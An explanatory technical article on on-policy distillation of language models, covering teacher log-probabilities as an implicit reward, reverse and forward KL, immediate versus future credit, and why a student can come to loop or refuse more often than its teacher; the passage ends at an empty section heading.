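# Teacher log-probabilities as an implicit reward in distillation: can a student be pushed toward behaviour its teacher rarely shows?

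## How does a teacher model score what a student writes?

On-policy distillation trains one language model, the student, using scores from another, the teacher. The student writes answers to a set of prompts. The teacher, which stays fixed, scores each word or word fragment in those answers based on the probability that it would have written the same one there. Training then makes the student more likely to write what scored well and less likely to write what scored badly. AI companies use the method to pass a large model's abilities to a smaller one, and in 2026 several also used it to merge specialist models into one general model.

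### Tokens, prefixes and log-probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write, a program samples one token from those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The prefix is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The probabilities depend on the prefix, so the same token can be nearly certain after one prefix and nearly impossible after another. A rollout is a complete answer that the student samples this way during training.

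The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which becomes extremely small over a few thousand tokens. Researchers therefore take the natural logarithm of each token's probability, called its log-probability and measured in nats, and add these instead of multiplying. A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0, a token with probability 0.5 has −0.69, and a token with probability 0.01 has −4.61. The closer the log-probability is to zero, the more expected the token. It measures only how expected a token is after its prefix, so a false statement can still score highly.

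### Whose text does the student learn from?

In the older form of distillation, the teacher writes the answers and the student learns to predict them token by token. This can fail when the student writes alone, because it then continues its own text, which may look quite unlike the teacher's. Helwig's *On-Policy Distillation (OPD)*, a 2026 documentation page for the training library verl, gives the example of a teacher that tends to write geometric proofs and a student that tends to write algebraic ones. The student is trained on many geometric proofs but still writes algebraic ones, and the training gives it no guidance on how to continue them.

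A student that learns only from the teacher's text never sees its own errors in training, so it doesn't practise recovering from them, and one early mistake can lead it further from anything it has seen. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the remedy to DAgger, a 2011 method for teaching a machine to imitate an expert. In the worst case, the damage from small imitation errors grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of an answer can quadruple the damage. DAgger reduces this growth by asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner actually reaches. This requires an expert that can recover from the learner's mistakes, and Song and Zheng treat it as an open question whether a language model used as a teacher can do so.

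On-policy distillation applies the same idea to text. Training text is on-policy if the current student wrote it, and off-policy if it came from any other source, including the teacher.

### Two measures of mismatch

Training measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at a given prefix, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average of the differences between their log-probabilities. Forward KL weights this average by the teacher's probabilities, so it is large when the student assigns low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL weights it by the student's probabilities, so it is large when the student assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Both are zero when the two models' probabilities are identical.

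Suppose that the vocabulary had only three tokens, "so", "thus" and "but", and that two different students stood at the same point in a proof:

| | "so" | "thus" | "but" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | | |
| Narrow student | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Broad student | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad student, which gives reasonable probability to both of the teacher's preferred words. This student also gives "but" a large probability, which has little effect on forward KL because the teacher gives that word a probability of only 0.01. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow student, which almost never writes "thus" but also rarely writes words that are unlikely under the teacher.

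This matters most when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses reverse KL because forward KL forces a small student to try to cover everything the teacher might write, and so to put probability on text the teacher would almost never produce. Reverse KL usually makes the student's output less varied.

### One score per answer, or one per token

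The training step uses methods from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model, such as the student, is a policy in which the situation is the prefix and the action is the next token. A reward is a number that measures how good an action or its outcome was. An advantage measures how much better the action did than some baseline, and it sets the weight of the update. A positive advantage raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it.

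When companies train models on mathematics by reinforcement learning, a program commonly checks the final answer and gives the whole rollout a single score. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by Kevin Lu from October 2025, describes a student that wrongly answers 21. The student learns that the answer is wrong, but not whether it mistook the order of operations or slipped in the arithmetic. Lu compares this to playing chess without a coach and hearing only who won. He compares on-policy distillation, which scores every token, to a chess program that grades every move from "blunder" to "brilliant". Scoring every token conveys an amount of information that grows with the length of the answer, while a single score conveys a roughly fixed amount.

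### One training step

At the start of the step, the student samples a rollout for each prompt in a batch. The system keeps the log-probability the student gave each token when sampling it.

The prompt and the finished rollout then go to the teacher. A model needs a thousand sequential runs to write a thousand tokens, but only one run to compute the probabilities at every position in existing text, so scoring is fast even when the teacher is large. The teacher adds no text of its own. Helwig explains that in verl it scores the rollout and emits one dummy token. The teacher must share the student's vocabulary, or the two models would split the same text into different tokens. For this reason, they often come from the same model family.

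Each token now has two log-probabilities, and the system subtracts one from the other:

teacher advantage = log-probability under the teacher − log-probability under the student

When the broad student in the table writes "but", the teacher's log-probability is −4.61 and the student's is −1.20, so the teacher advantage is about −3.4. When it writes "so", the log-probabilities are −0.69 and −1.05, and the advantage is about +0.36. The average of the three possible advantages, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.78, which is the reverse KL with its sign changed. Raising the average advantage therefore reduces the mismatch between the student and the teacher. The teacher's log-probability acts as an implicit reward in this calculation, although nobody designed it as one.

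Finally, the update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage's size. The updated student then writes new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

Methods differ in which scores they use to judge a token. Thinking Machines used only the token's own score (immediate credit). Gu and colleagues also counted the scores of all the tokens that follow (future credit), since an early token affects which prefixes come later. Lu concedes that future credit is mathematically more correct, but found no improvement from it in practice.

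### Origins, cost and present use

The method took its present form in 2023, when two groups published versions of it for language models. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, trained students of 77 to 800 million parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) under a teacher of about 3 billion. Their on-policy version improved the students 2.1 times as much as older kinds of distillation on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic problems. They allowed for either direction of KL and found that the best choice depended on the task. Gu and colleagues worked with students of up to 7 billion parameters and put the reverse KL into the form of a reinforcement-learning update.

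The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) drew wide attention to how little compute on-policy distillation can need. It compares two ways of improving the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from teacher-written text and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest of 30 questions. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

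Thinking Machines set out to replicate this and raised a similar model from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. Lu estimates that reaching 70% with more teacher-written text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation. The higher figure includes the computation needed to generate that text, the lower one leaves it out, and both extrapolate a trend from 400,000 prompts to 2 million. Another experiment trained a teacher with reinforcement learning, then distilled it back into the model it had started from. The distillation took a fiftieth to a hundredth as much computation as the reinforcement learning, which had to come first. All of these savings assume that a good teacher already exists.

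By 2026 such teachers were plentiful, because developers had begun to train a separate specialist for each field. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of 309 billion parameters whose developers sent each prompt to the specialist in its subject and used the difference of log-probabilities as the advantage, by default together with a reward for the outcome. The student beat its best teacher on eight of twelve benchmarks, including AIME 2025 (94.1 against 93.9), but scored well below it on BrowseComp, a test of web research (45.4 against 51.7). *GLM-5* (2026) applies the same formula with earlier versions of the model itself as teachers, in a final round of distillation that recovers skills that later training had weakened.

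Other developers changed how the score is computed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes merging specialists with reverse KL. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), that merger used more than ten teachers and compared probabilities over the full vocabulary, whereas the basic method scores only the token the student wrote. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports merging twelve specialists with reverse KL as the entire training objective. *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses forward KL over the teacher's 32 most probable tokens and pools the rest into one remainder. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also counts the Kimi team among the adopters. These variants differ enough that a finding about one need not hold for another, especially *Micius-Flash*, which weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities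 rather than the student's.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, calls on-policy distillation a core technique whose training dynamics "remain poorly understood".

### Scores and writing

In an example from the Thinking Machines post, a small Qwen student was given a trick question about how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, a much larger Qwen model, answers correctly when it writes its own response. When it graded the student's response, it gave low scores to the phrases that began the mistaken reasoning but did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the text before it.

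A teacher model uses the same next-token probabilities to write its own text and to score a student's, but the prefixes differ. To score a student, it computes the probability of each token the student wrote, given the student's preceding text, including any mistakes. The teacher may never make those mistakes when it continues its own text. Because on-policy distillation trains on the scores, a developer also needs to know how the teacher scores bad student answers, and reading the teacher's own excellent answers doesn't reveal much about that.

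Cui and colleagues argue that a teacher's scores can reward behaviour the teacher rarely shows. They report a student that began repeating itself endlessly when trained with a teacher that hardly ever does so. Can the scores really have this effect, and if so, under what conditions?

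## In what sense is the teacher's log-probability a reward?

In on-policy distillation, the developer trains the student only to minimize the reverse KL between student and teacher. Writing out this objective for a single token shows where the implicit reward comes from.

### Splitting the reverse KL

Take one prefix that the student has written. Let p(a) be the probability that the student gives to token a at that point, and q(a) the teacher's probability for the same token. The reverse KL is then the average of log p(a) − log q(a) over the student's choices. Averaging the two logarithms separately and changing the sign gives:

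−(reverse KL) = average of log q(a) + average of −log p(a)

The last term is the student's entropy, which measures how spread out its choices are. It is zero when the student always writes the same token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Minimising the reverse KL is the same as maximising the sum of these two terms. A reinforcement-learning system would maximise the first term if log q(a) were the reward for writing token a, which is how Cui and colleagues define the teacher's implicit reward.

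The example with "so", "thus" and "but" shows what each term does. The teacher's probabilities were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The table below adds two more students, one that always writes "so" and one that copies the teacher exactly.

| Student | Average teacher log-probability | Entropy | Sum (minus the reverse KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad (0.35, 0.35, 0.30) | −1.874 | 1.096 | −0.778 |
| Narrow (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | −0.734 | 0.358 | −0.376 |
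| Always writes "so" | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Exact copy of the teacher | −0.742 | 0.742 | 0 |

The student that always writes "so" has the best average score, higher even than the student that copies the teacher, because "so" is the teacher's most likely token. Training on the score alone would push every student towards that word. With the entropy term included, the copy is the best of the four overall.

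Developers can shift the balance between the two terms by computing the teacher's log-probabilities at a different temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities. A temperature of 0.75 multiplies every teacher log-probability by about 1.33 and adds a constant that is the same for all tokens at a given prefix. It leaves the student's entropy unchanged. Cui and colleagues adopted 0.75 for one of their settings after a small pilot. They also added a third term to the objective, a weak penalty for drifting away from the student's starting point.

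### From the score to the update

At a given prefix, the update weights each sampled token by its teacher advantage, A(a) = log q(a) − log p(a). On average over many samples, this moves the student's parameters in exactly the direction that lowers the reverse KL at that prefix fastest, which is its negative gradient.

To see why, change the parameters slightly, so that each probability p(a) changes by a small amount Δp(a). The reverse KL is the sum of p(a) × [log p(a) − log q(a)] over all tokens, and it changes for two reasons:

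- The weights p(a) change. This contributes the sum of Δp(a) × [log p(a) − log q(a)].
- The log p(a) inside the brackets changes by Δp(a)/p(a). Multiplied by the weight p(a), this contributes the sum of all the Δp(a), which is zero because the probabilities must still add up to 1.

Only the first contribution remains, and its bracket is the teacher advantage with the sign changed. Since Δp(a) equals p(a) times the change in log p(a), the result is again an average over the student's own choices:

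change in reverse KL = −average of [A(a) × change in log p(a)]

Sampling tokens from the student and weighting each by its advantage estimates this average. Versions that use the full vocabulary compute it exactly, but for a model such as Qwen3 they must handle about 150,000 tokens at every position.

The result holds only if the teacher gives nonzero probability to every token the student might write; otherwise the logarithm is infinite. The software must also treat the advantage as a fixed number. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* warns that letting gradients flow through the advantage silently changes what the training optimises. The match is exact only when the rollouts come from the current student. Cui and colleagues make two updates from each batch of 256 rollouts, so the second update uses text from a slightly older student. They also limit how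 far an update can move a token's probability.

Because the update has the standard form, existing reinforcement-learning software needs little change. Thinking Machines says that if the code already penalises drift from a reference model, developers may need to edit only one line to replace that model with the teacher. According to LMSYS (2026), developers using the training software Miles can set the task reward to zero, so that the update relies entirely on the teacher's signal.

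### Why the score and the advantage can disagree

When the narrow student writes "so", the teacher's score is −0.69, the highest of any token at that prefix. The teacher advantage is −0.59, because the student writes "so" 90% of the time and the teacher would write it only half the time. The update therefore pushes "so" down. For "thus", the score is slightly lower, at −0.71, but the advantage is +1.69. Score and advantage rank these tokens differently, so it matters which one an experiment reports.

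The advantage of "thus" also shrinks during training as the student writes "thus" more often, and it reaches zero when the student's probability equals the teacher's 49%. A point for a correct answer doesn't shrink as a model answers correctly more often. So, strictly speaking, the reward is the teacher's log-probability, which is fixed for a given token and prefix. The teacher advantage is the weight in the update, and it combines this reward with the effect of the entropy term.

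### Most tokens receive a penalty

The average teacher advantage at a prefix is minus the reverse KL, so it can never be positive. The advantage is the logarithm of q(a)/p(a), and log x is at most x − 1, so the average advantage is at most the average of q(a)/p(a), minus 1. Averaging weights each ratio by p(a), which leaves the sum of the teacher's probabilities q(a) over the tokens the student can write. That sum is at most 1, so the average advantage is at most zero.

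Individual tokens can still have positive advantages, as "thus" does, but the typical token has a negative one. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) plotted the two models' probabilities at the start of a training run on mathematics, and most of the tokens the student sampled had negative advantages. Both models had 7 billion parameters, and the teacher was a version of the student with further training on reasoning.

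A "high" advantage therefore often means only a small penalty. Suppose the tokens of one rollout have an average advantage of −0.05 and those of another −0.40. Training penalizes both, but the first less. According to Cui and colleagues, when most advantages are negative, the update mainly lowers probabilities by different amounts.

A small penalty can still leave a token more probable than before, because whatever the other tokens lose has to go somewhere. Oh, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KL for a KL*, use the fact that subtracting the same number from every advantage at a prefix leaves the average update unchanged. The number multiplies the sum of the Δp(a), which is zero. If one subtracts the average advantage, what remains shows which tokens the update favours:

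| Narrow student | Teacher advantage | Advantage minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| "so" | −0.59 | −0.21 |
| "thus" | +1.69 | +2.07 |
| "but" | 0 | +0.38 |

The student and teacher assign the same probability to "but", yet the average update makes it slightly more probable because "so" loses probability. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) derives a gradient formula that includes the same comparison with the average.

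This calculation works only for alternative tokens at the same prefix. Once two rollouts differ by a token, their prefixes differ too, so the calculation doesn't determine whether a whole rollout with mild penalties becomes more common. That also depends on how the student's parameters link one prefix to another, and this link matters for how updates might increase repetition.

### What happens where the models agree

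If the student and teacher have identical probabilities at a prefix, every advantage there is zero and the update does nothing, however good or bad the text so far is. The wrong answer about the ice cubes was close to this case because both models gave it high probability given the reasoning before it.

The push can also be weak where the models disagree. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that, for a small idealised update at one prefix, the reverse KL falls at a rate equal to the variance of the advantage across the tokens the student might write. For the broad student, this variance is about 2.95. A student that writes "so" 99.8% of the time and each of the other words 0.1% of the time has a similar reverse KL (0.68, compared with 0.78 for the broad student), but its variance is only about 0.06. Its reverse KL therefore falls about fifty times more slowly,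 because it almost never tries the alternatives and nearly every sample carries the same mild penalty.

The same paper shows that if tokens with higher advantages tend to lead to worse outcomes, a sufficiently small update lowers both the mismatch with the teacher and the expected task reward. Closer agreement with the teacher therefore doesn't guarantee better answers, even in an idealised calculation without sampling noise.

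Thinking Machines nevertheless calls reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low value always corresponds to a high probability of desirable behaviour from the teacher's point of view. The algebra supports only the narrower claim that a low reverse KL at a prefix means the student and teacher agree about the next token there. It doesn't mean that the teacher would have reached that prefix, or that a good answer can still follow from it.

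### Immediate and future credit

The calculation so far treats the prefix as fixed, but the student generated it. An early token can score well itself and still lead to text that has very low probability under the teacher.

If rₜ is the teacher advantage of token t, the sum of rₜ over an answer's tokens is the answer's log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student, because log-probabilities add. The average of this sum over the student's answers is the negative of the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over whole answers. *GR-OPD* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the gradient of this average into a part that matches each token to the teacher locally and a part that credits each token with the advantages of later tokens. The usual update keeps only the local part.

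Fu and colleagues cover both choices with a single formula, which uses a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

credit for token t = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + … (up to the last token)

The update changes each token's log-probability in proportion to this credit. With γ = 0, only the token's own advantage counts, which is immediate credit. With γ = 1, all later advantages also count in full, and the average update is the true gradient for whole answers. With γ between 0 and 1, advantages count for less the later they come. At γ = 0.99, an advantage 100 tokens later counts for 37% of its value, and one 1,000 tokens later for about 0.004%. The credit leaves out advantages from before token t because the choice of token t can't affect them, so they would cancel out on average.

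Immediate credit therefore drops the sum rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + … + r_T from the credit of each token. Suppose that the student can continue a solution in two ways:

| Next token | Its own advantage | Average advantage of the next 100 tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Guess" | −0.1 | −0.05 | −5.1 |
| "Check" | −1.0 | −0.01 | −2.0 |

Immediate credit favours "Guess", which has the smaller penalty of its own, but full future credit favours "Check", because the two models agree more closely about what follows it. Neither calculation measures whether the solution is right.

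*A Formula-Driven Survey* notes that immediate credit gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient at each prefix but generally a biased one for whole answers. Piskorz and colleagues make a related point about the software, which averages the mismatch over prefixes the student wrote but treats those prefixes as fixed when it computes the update. The total it reports can match the reverse KL of whole answers even though the update doesn't follow the gradient of that KL.

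Full future credit also puts pressure on answer length. The average advantage at every prefix is zero or negative, so each further token is expected to increase the total penalty or leave it unchanged. The total is smaller for answers that end early or continue through text on which the student and teacher agree. Under immediate credit, later penalties don't affect the choice to continue or stop.

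### Why developers drop future credit

Each update relies on a limited sample of rollouts, so it is less reliable the more its direction varies from sample to sample. Fu and colleagues compare the worst-case variance under two ways of assigning credit, assuming that each advantage and each token's gradient is bounded. With immediate credit, the update for an answer of T tokens is a sum of T bounded terms, so its variance grows at most in proportion to T². With credit for the whole answer, each of the T gradients is multiplied by a sum of up to T advantages, so the update can grow in proportion to T² and its variance in proportion to T⁴.

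Doubling the length of an answer therefore multiplies the upper bound on the variance by 4 under immediate credit and by 16 under full credit. For 1,000 tokens, T² is a million and T⁴ is a trillion. The actual variance may be far lower than the bound. The assumption that advantages are bounded is also doubtful, because an advantage can become extremely negative when the teacher gives a token almost no probability.

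Fu and colleagues also tried the formula on a toy problem. A network with about 4,000 parameters learned from two teachers to move a point along a line, to the left in one task and to the right in the other. It learned to move towards both targets with γ = 0, but with γ = 1 it often drifted away and settled in the wrong place. In several runs, the variance at γ = 0.75 or 1 stayed at least ten times higher than at smaller values of γ. These results support the direction of the argument but provide little evidence about how large the effect is in language models.

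Wang and colleagues tested this more directly in language models. They gave all tokens in a rollout the same credit, based on a weighted average of the rollout's advantages and a comparison with other answers to the same prompt. With γ = 0.99, the weights fell along the answer, so the first 300 tokens carried about 95% of the total weight, although answers could run to 28,672 tokens. With γ = 1, all positions counted equally. In the three teacher–student pairs they compared, students trained with γ = 1 eventually got worse at the task while their answers grew longer, whereas those trained with γ = 0.99 kept improving.

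Noise may be only part of the reason for this difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's scores become less reliable late in an answer, as the student's text becomes less like anything the teacher would write. Future credit would then add misleading information as well as variance, and collecting more rollouts would not correct the misleading information.

Discounting and subtracting an average both reduce variance, but only discounting changes what the student is trained towards. Oh and colleagues reduce the noise of immediate credit by subtracting the average advantage at each prefix, which leaves the average update the same. When the broad student writes "but", for example, the weight changes from −3.40 to −2.62.

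### The reward in direct preference optimisation

The idea that a language model's probabilities contain a reward is older than its use in on-policy distillation. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers without building a separate reward model. It starts from a common form of reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this training. The penalty is a reverse KL multiplied by a number β.

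For any given reward, the best possible model under this rule multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the exponential of reward/β, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

reward = β × log (trained model's probability / reference model's probability) + a constant for each prompt

If training came close to the best solution, the change in a model's probabilities shows what the training rewarded. For example, if training made one answer ten times as probable and left another unchanged, the first answer's reward must have been higher by about 2.3 × β.

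Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that on-policy distillation fits the same form. They add and subtract the log-probability under a third model, the reference:

−(reverse KL to the teacher) = average of log (teacher's probability / reference's probability) − (reverse KL to the reference)

The reference cancels out, so it can be any model at all, but it determines how the objective divides into a reward and a penalty. Suppose that the broad student, which writes "but" 30% of the time, came from an earlier model that wrote it 0.1% of the time. The teacher's probability for "but" is still 1%:

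| Reference | Reward for "but" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Every token equally likely | −3.51 | Low entropy |
| The earlier model | +2.30 | Moving away from the earlier model |
| The current student | −3.40 | None at this point in training |

If the reference gives every token equal probability, the reward is the teacher's log-probability plus a constant, and the penalty is the entropy term in another form. If the reference is an earlier model, the reward has the same form as in direct preference optimisation. If the reference is the current student, the reward is the teacher advantage.

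The reward for "but" is positive in one row and negative in the others, although all three rows describe the same objective and lead to the same update. In the positive row, the penalty outweighs the reward because the student already writes "but" far more often than the earlier model did. Anyone who says a teacher "rewards" some behaviour therefore needs to specify whether the comparison is with other tokens, with an earlier model, or with what the student does now.

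The similarity to direct preference optimisation is closest when the teacher was trained from the reference model by reinforcement learning, as when developers train specialists from one model and then merge them back into it. The log-ratio then reflects what the specialists' training rewarded. When the teacher is a larger model with a different history, the log-ratio also reflects differences in size, style and training data that no one chose as a reward. Yang and colleagues suggest using the teacher's own earlier version as the reference in such cases, which requires access to that version and more computation.

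Standard on-policy distillation always gives the reward and the penalty equal weight (β = 1). Yang and colleagues make β adjustable. When β is not 1, the reference no longer cancels out, so the choice of reference affects training, and the teacher is no longer the optimal solution to the objective.

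## Should the student not simply end up like its teacher?

When the reward and the penalty have equal weight, no student can do better than an exact copy of the teacher, so training that keeps lowering the reverse KL should make the student more like its teacher. If the teacher rarely falls into a repetition loop, the fully trained student should rarely do so either.

The student should end up like its teacher if it is able to copy the teacher, there is only one teacher, and training minimizes the reverse KL over whole answers. If any of these conditions fails, the best student can differ from the teacher, sometimes greatly.

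### When the teacher is the only optimum

*Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) gives a short proof that the reverse KL over whole answers reaches zero only if the student's and teacher's distributions are identical. The reverse KL is always finite because a language model gives every possible answer some probability. Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, start from the same optimum but object to it, because a student that copies everything also copies the teacher's less useful answers.

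The proof also limits how often a student close to the optimum can show a rare behaviour. As an illustration, let the teacher loop in 0.1% of its answers. Sorting answers into those with a loop and those without can hide differences between the models but never create them. The reverse KL over whole answers is therefore at least as large as the reverse KL between the two looping rates:

| Student's looping rate | Smallest possible reverse KL (nats per answer) |
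|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.014 |
| 5% | 0.148 |
| 50% | 2.76 |
| 100% | 6.91 |

The objective penalizes every increase in looping, but the penalty is small when averaged over a long answer. If a student always loops, but behaves exactly as the teacher would once inside the loop, its total mismatch is 6.91 nats, all of it at the point where the loop starts. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, that averages about 0.007 nats per token, so a low average mismatch during training doesn't rule out a student that loops every time.

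Leaving out future credit doesn't change the optimum for a student that can match the teacher after each prefix separately. Immediate credit reduces the mismatch at each prefix independently, and all the mismatches can reach zero together.

A student can take a long time to match its teacher, because it learns slowly about tokens it rarely samples. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the direct push on a token approaches zero as the student's probability for that token does. The optimum stays the same, but a training run of ordinary length might never reach it.

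Students do end up near their teachers when the two models are closely related. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then distilled the result back into the original model using immediate credit. The student's average over four mathematics contests rose from 15.4% to 46.5%, compared with the teacher's 46.0%, and its answers were about as long as the teacher's. In programming, the student reached 60.8% and the teacher 61.2%. The student could clearly represent this teacher, which was the same size and had started from the same parameters.

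### Without the entropy term

Suppose that a developer used the teacher's log-probability as a plain reward and left out the student's entropy. The average score is then highest when the student puts all its probability on one answer, the one that the teacher finds most probable. If the entropy term keeps a weight α, the optimum lies in between:

best student's probability for an answer = (teacher's probability)^(1/α), rescaled to add up to 1

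At α = 1 this is the teacher. As α approaches 0, every answer except the most probable one disappears.

The most probable answer may be one that the teacher almost never gives. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.45 at each of 100 steps, the text made of those tokens has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. No other text of that length is more probable, but the teacher will almost certainly never write it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar calculation to explain why random sampling almost never produces the most probable text.

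Refusals are another example. Suppose a teacher refuses 1% of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise gives a helpful answer in one of a million equally likely wordings. Each helpful wording has a probability of about one in a million, so the refusal is by far the most probable single answer. A student trained only to maximise the teacher's log-probability would refuse every time. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) notes that refusals could become the most probable output in this way even if the model refuses only 1% of the time.

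The same work searched for the most probable outputs of real models on 1,000 prompts. For LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, the most probable output was empty for 70% of the prompts. With the empty output blocked, 17.2% of the most probable outputs from its 7-billion-parameter version were a fragment of typesetting code that closes a block. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) reports that LLaMA's most probable output often repeats the prompt, and that the problem is worst for open-ended questions. The probability for such questions is split among many good answers, so a stock phrase can be more probable than any one of them.

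Most of these outputs are short, because every extra token can only lower an answer's total log-probability. Loops are more likely with immediate credit, because without the entropy term the student would learn to write the teacher's most likely token after every prefix. This is called greedy decoding, and according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, it is known for producing flat, repetitive text that easily falls into loops.

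Standard on-policy distillation avoids this problem because it keeps the entropy term at full weight. Scoring at a lower teacher temperature weakens this protection slightly. Cui and colleagues used a temperature of 0.75 in one setting, which has the same effect on the optimum at a prefix as α = 0.75. For a teacher with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the target becomes about 0.505, 0.492 and 0.003. The rare token becomes rarer, so lowering the temperature is unlikely to produce rare behaviour unless that behaviour consists of tokens that were already the most likely after their prefixes.

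### A student that cannot copy everything

A small student may be unable to match a large teacher after every prefix. Reverse KL then favours a student with a narrow output distribution, a tendency that *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) calls "mode-seeking". For long answers, the result also depends on how well the student can imitate each kind of answer.

Let c be a course of action, such as a method of proof, that the student chooses early in its answer. Write p(c) and q(c) for the student's and teacher's probabilities of choosing it, and m(c) for the later mismatch that the student cannot avoid after that choice. The total mismatch is:

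reverse KL of whole answers = sum over c of p(c) × [log p(c) − log q(c) + m(c)]

If the student can set p(c) freely, the total is smallest when:

p(c) = q(c) × e^(−m(c)), rescaled to add up to 1

The result has the same form as the optimum in direct preference optimisation, with the teacher as the reference model and future mismatch as a negative reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets such an optimum as a prior belief updated on evidence. The student gives more probability to courses of action that are both likely under the teacher and easy to imitate.

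Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, give an example in which an answer has two tokens, each of them a, b or c. The teacher is equally likely to choose any of the three as the first token. After b or c, the student can match the teacher exactly. After a, the teacher's probabilities for a, b and c as the second token are about 0.25, 0.73 and 0.02, but the student's design forces it to give b and c equal probability. The closest it can get is 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, which leaves a mismatch of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

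Since e^(−ln 2) is one half, the student should give token a half the weight it gives b or c, so the optimal first-token probabilities are 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. With immediate credit the student stays at 1/3 for each, because its first-token probabilities already match the teacher's. Agrawal and colleagues reward answers that begin with b, so future credit raises the expected reward from 1/3 to 2/5. If they rewarded a instead, future credit would lower it from 1/3 to 1/5. The example shows that the two kinds of credit can lead to different students, but which student is better depends on the task.

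#### A loop as the easiest course of action

Over hundreds of tokens, the same formula can turn a rare behaviour into the normal one. In an invented example, the first token of an answer starts either a loop or ordinary text, and 499 tokens follow. The teacher starts a loop with probability 0.001 and the student with probability 0.05. Inside the loop, both models give the next token a probability close to 1, so the mismatch totals only 0.4 nats. Ordinary text is harder for the student to imitate, and the mismatch there stays at 0.3 nats per token however long the student trains.

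| First choice | Teacher's probability | Unavoidable later mismatch | Probability × e^(−mismatch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 0.001 | 0.4 | about 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Ordinary text | 0.999 | 149.7 | about 10⁻⁶⁵ |

The student closest to the teacher, measured by reverse KL over whole answers, almost always loops. Its reverse KL is about 7.3 nats, of which 6.9 come from starting a loop every time and 0.4 from the loop itself. A student that started loops as rarely as the teacher would have a reverse KL of about 150 nats.

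At the break-even point, where the best student loops half the time, ordinary text is penalised 6.9 nats more than the loop, which is the logarithm of 0.999/0.001. About 23 ordinary tokens are enough to produce this difference. The conclusion also holds for a much better student. At a penalty of 0.01 nats per ordinary token, the best student would loop in 9% of 500-token answers, ninety times the teacher's rate. It would loop in most answers longer than about 730 tokens, and reasoning models often write thousands.

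Immediate credit has the opposite effect. The advantage of starting a loop is log 0.001 − log 0.05, or −3.9 nats, while the advantage of starting ordinary text is +0.05. The update therefore pushes the student's looping rate from 5% towards 0.1%, regardless of the reward for later text. Most papers use this simplified training method, according to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026). Cui and colleagues also use it, so the whole-answer optimum cannot by itself explain the loops in their experiments.

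One of the example's two premises, that the teacher gives loop tokens high probability, has some experimental support. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes a test in which an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher took over student answers 200 tokens after repetition had begun, writing its most likely token each time. The teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases. These loops were already well under way, and the teacher may give the first few repetitions lower probability.

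The other premise, that the mismatch in ordinary text is unavoidable, is less certain. A student usually gets better at imitating ordinary text as it trains, so it gains less by looping. But under full future credit, a student might start looping before it has improved, and then it would write too little ordinary text to learn from.

#### Sums, averages and the choice of prefixes

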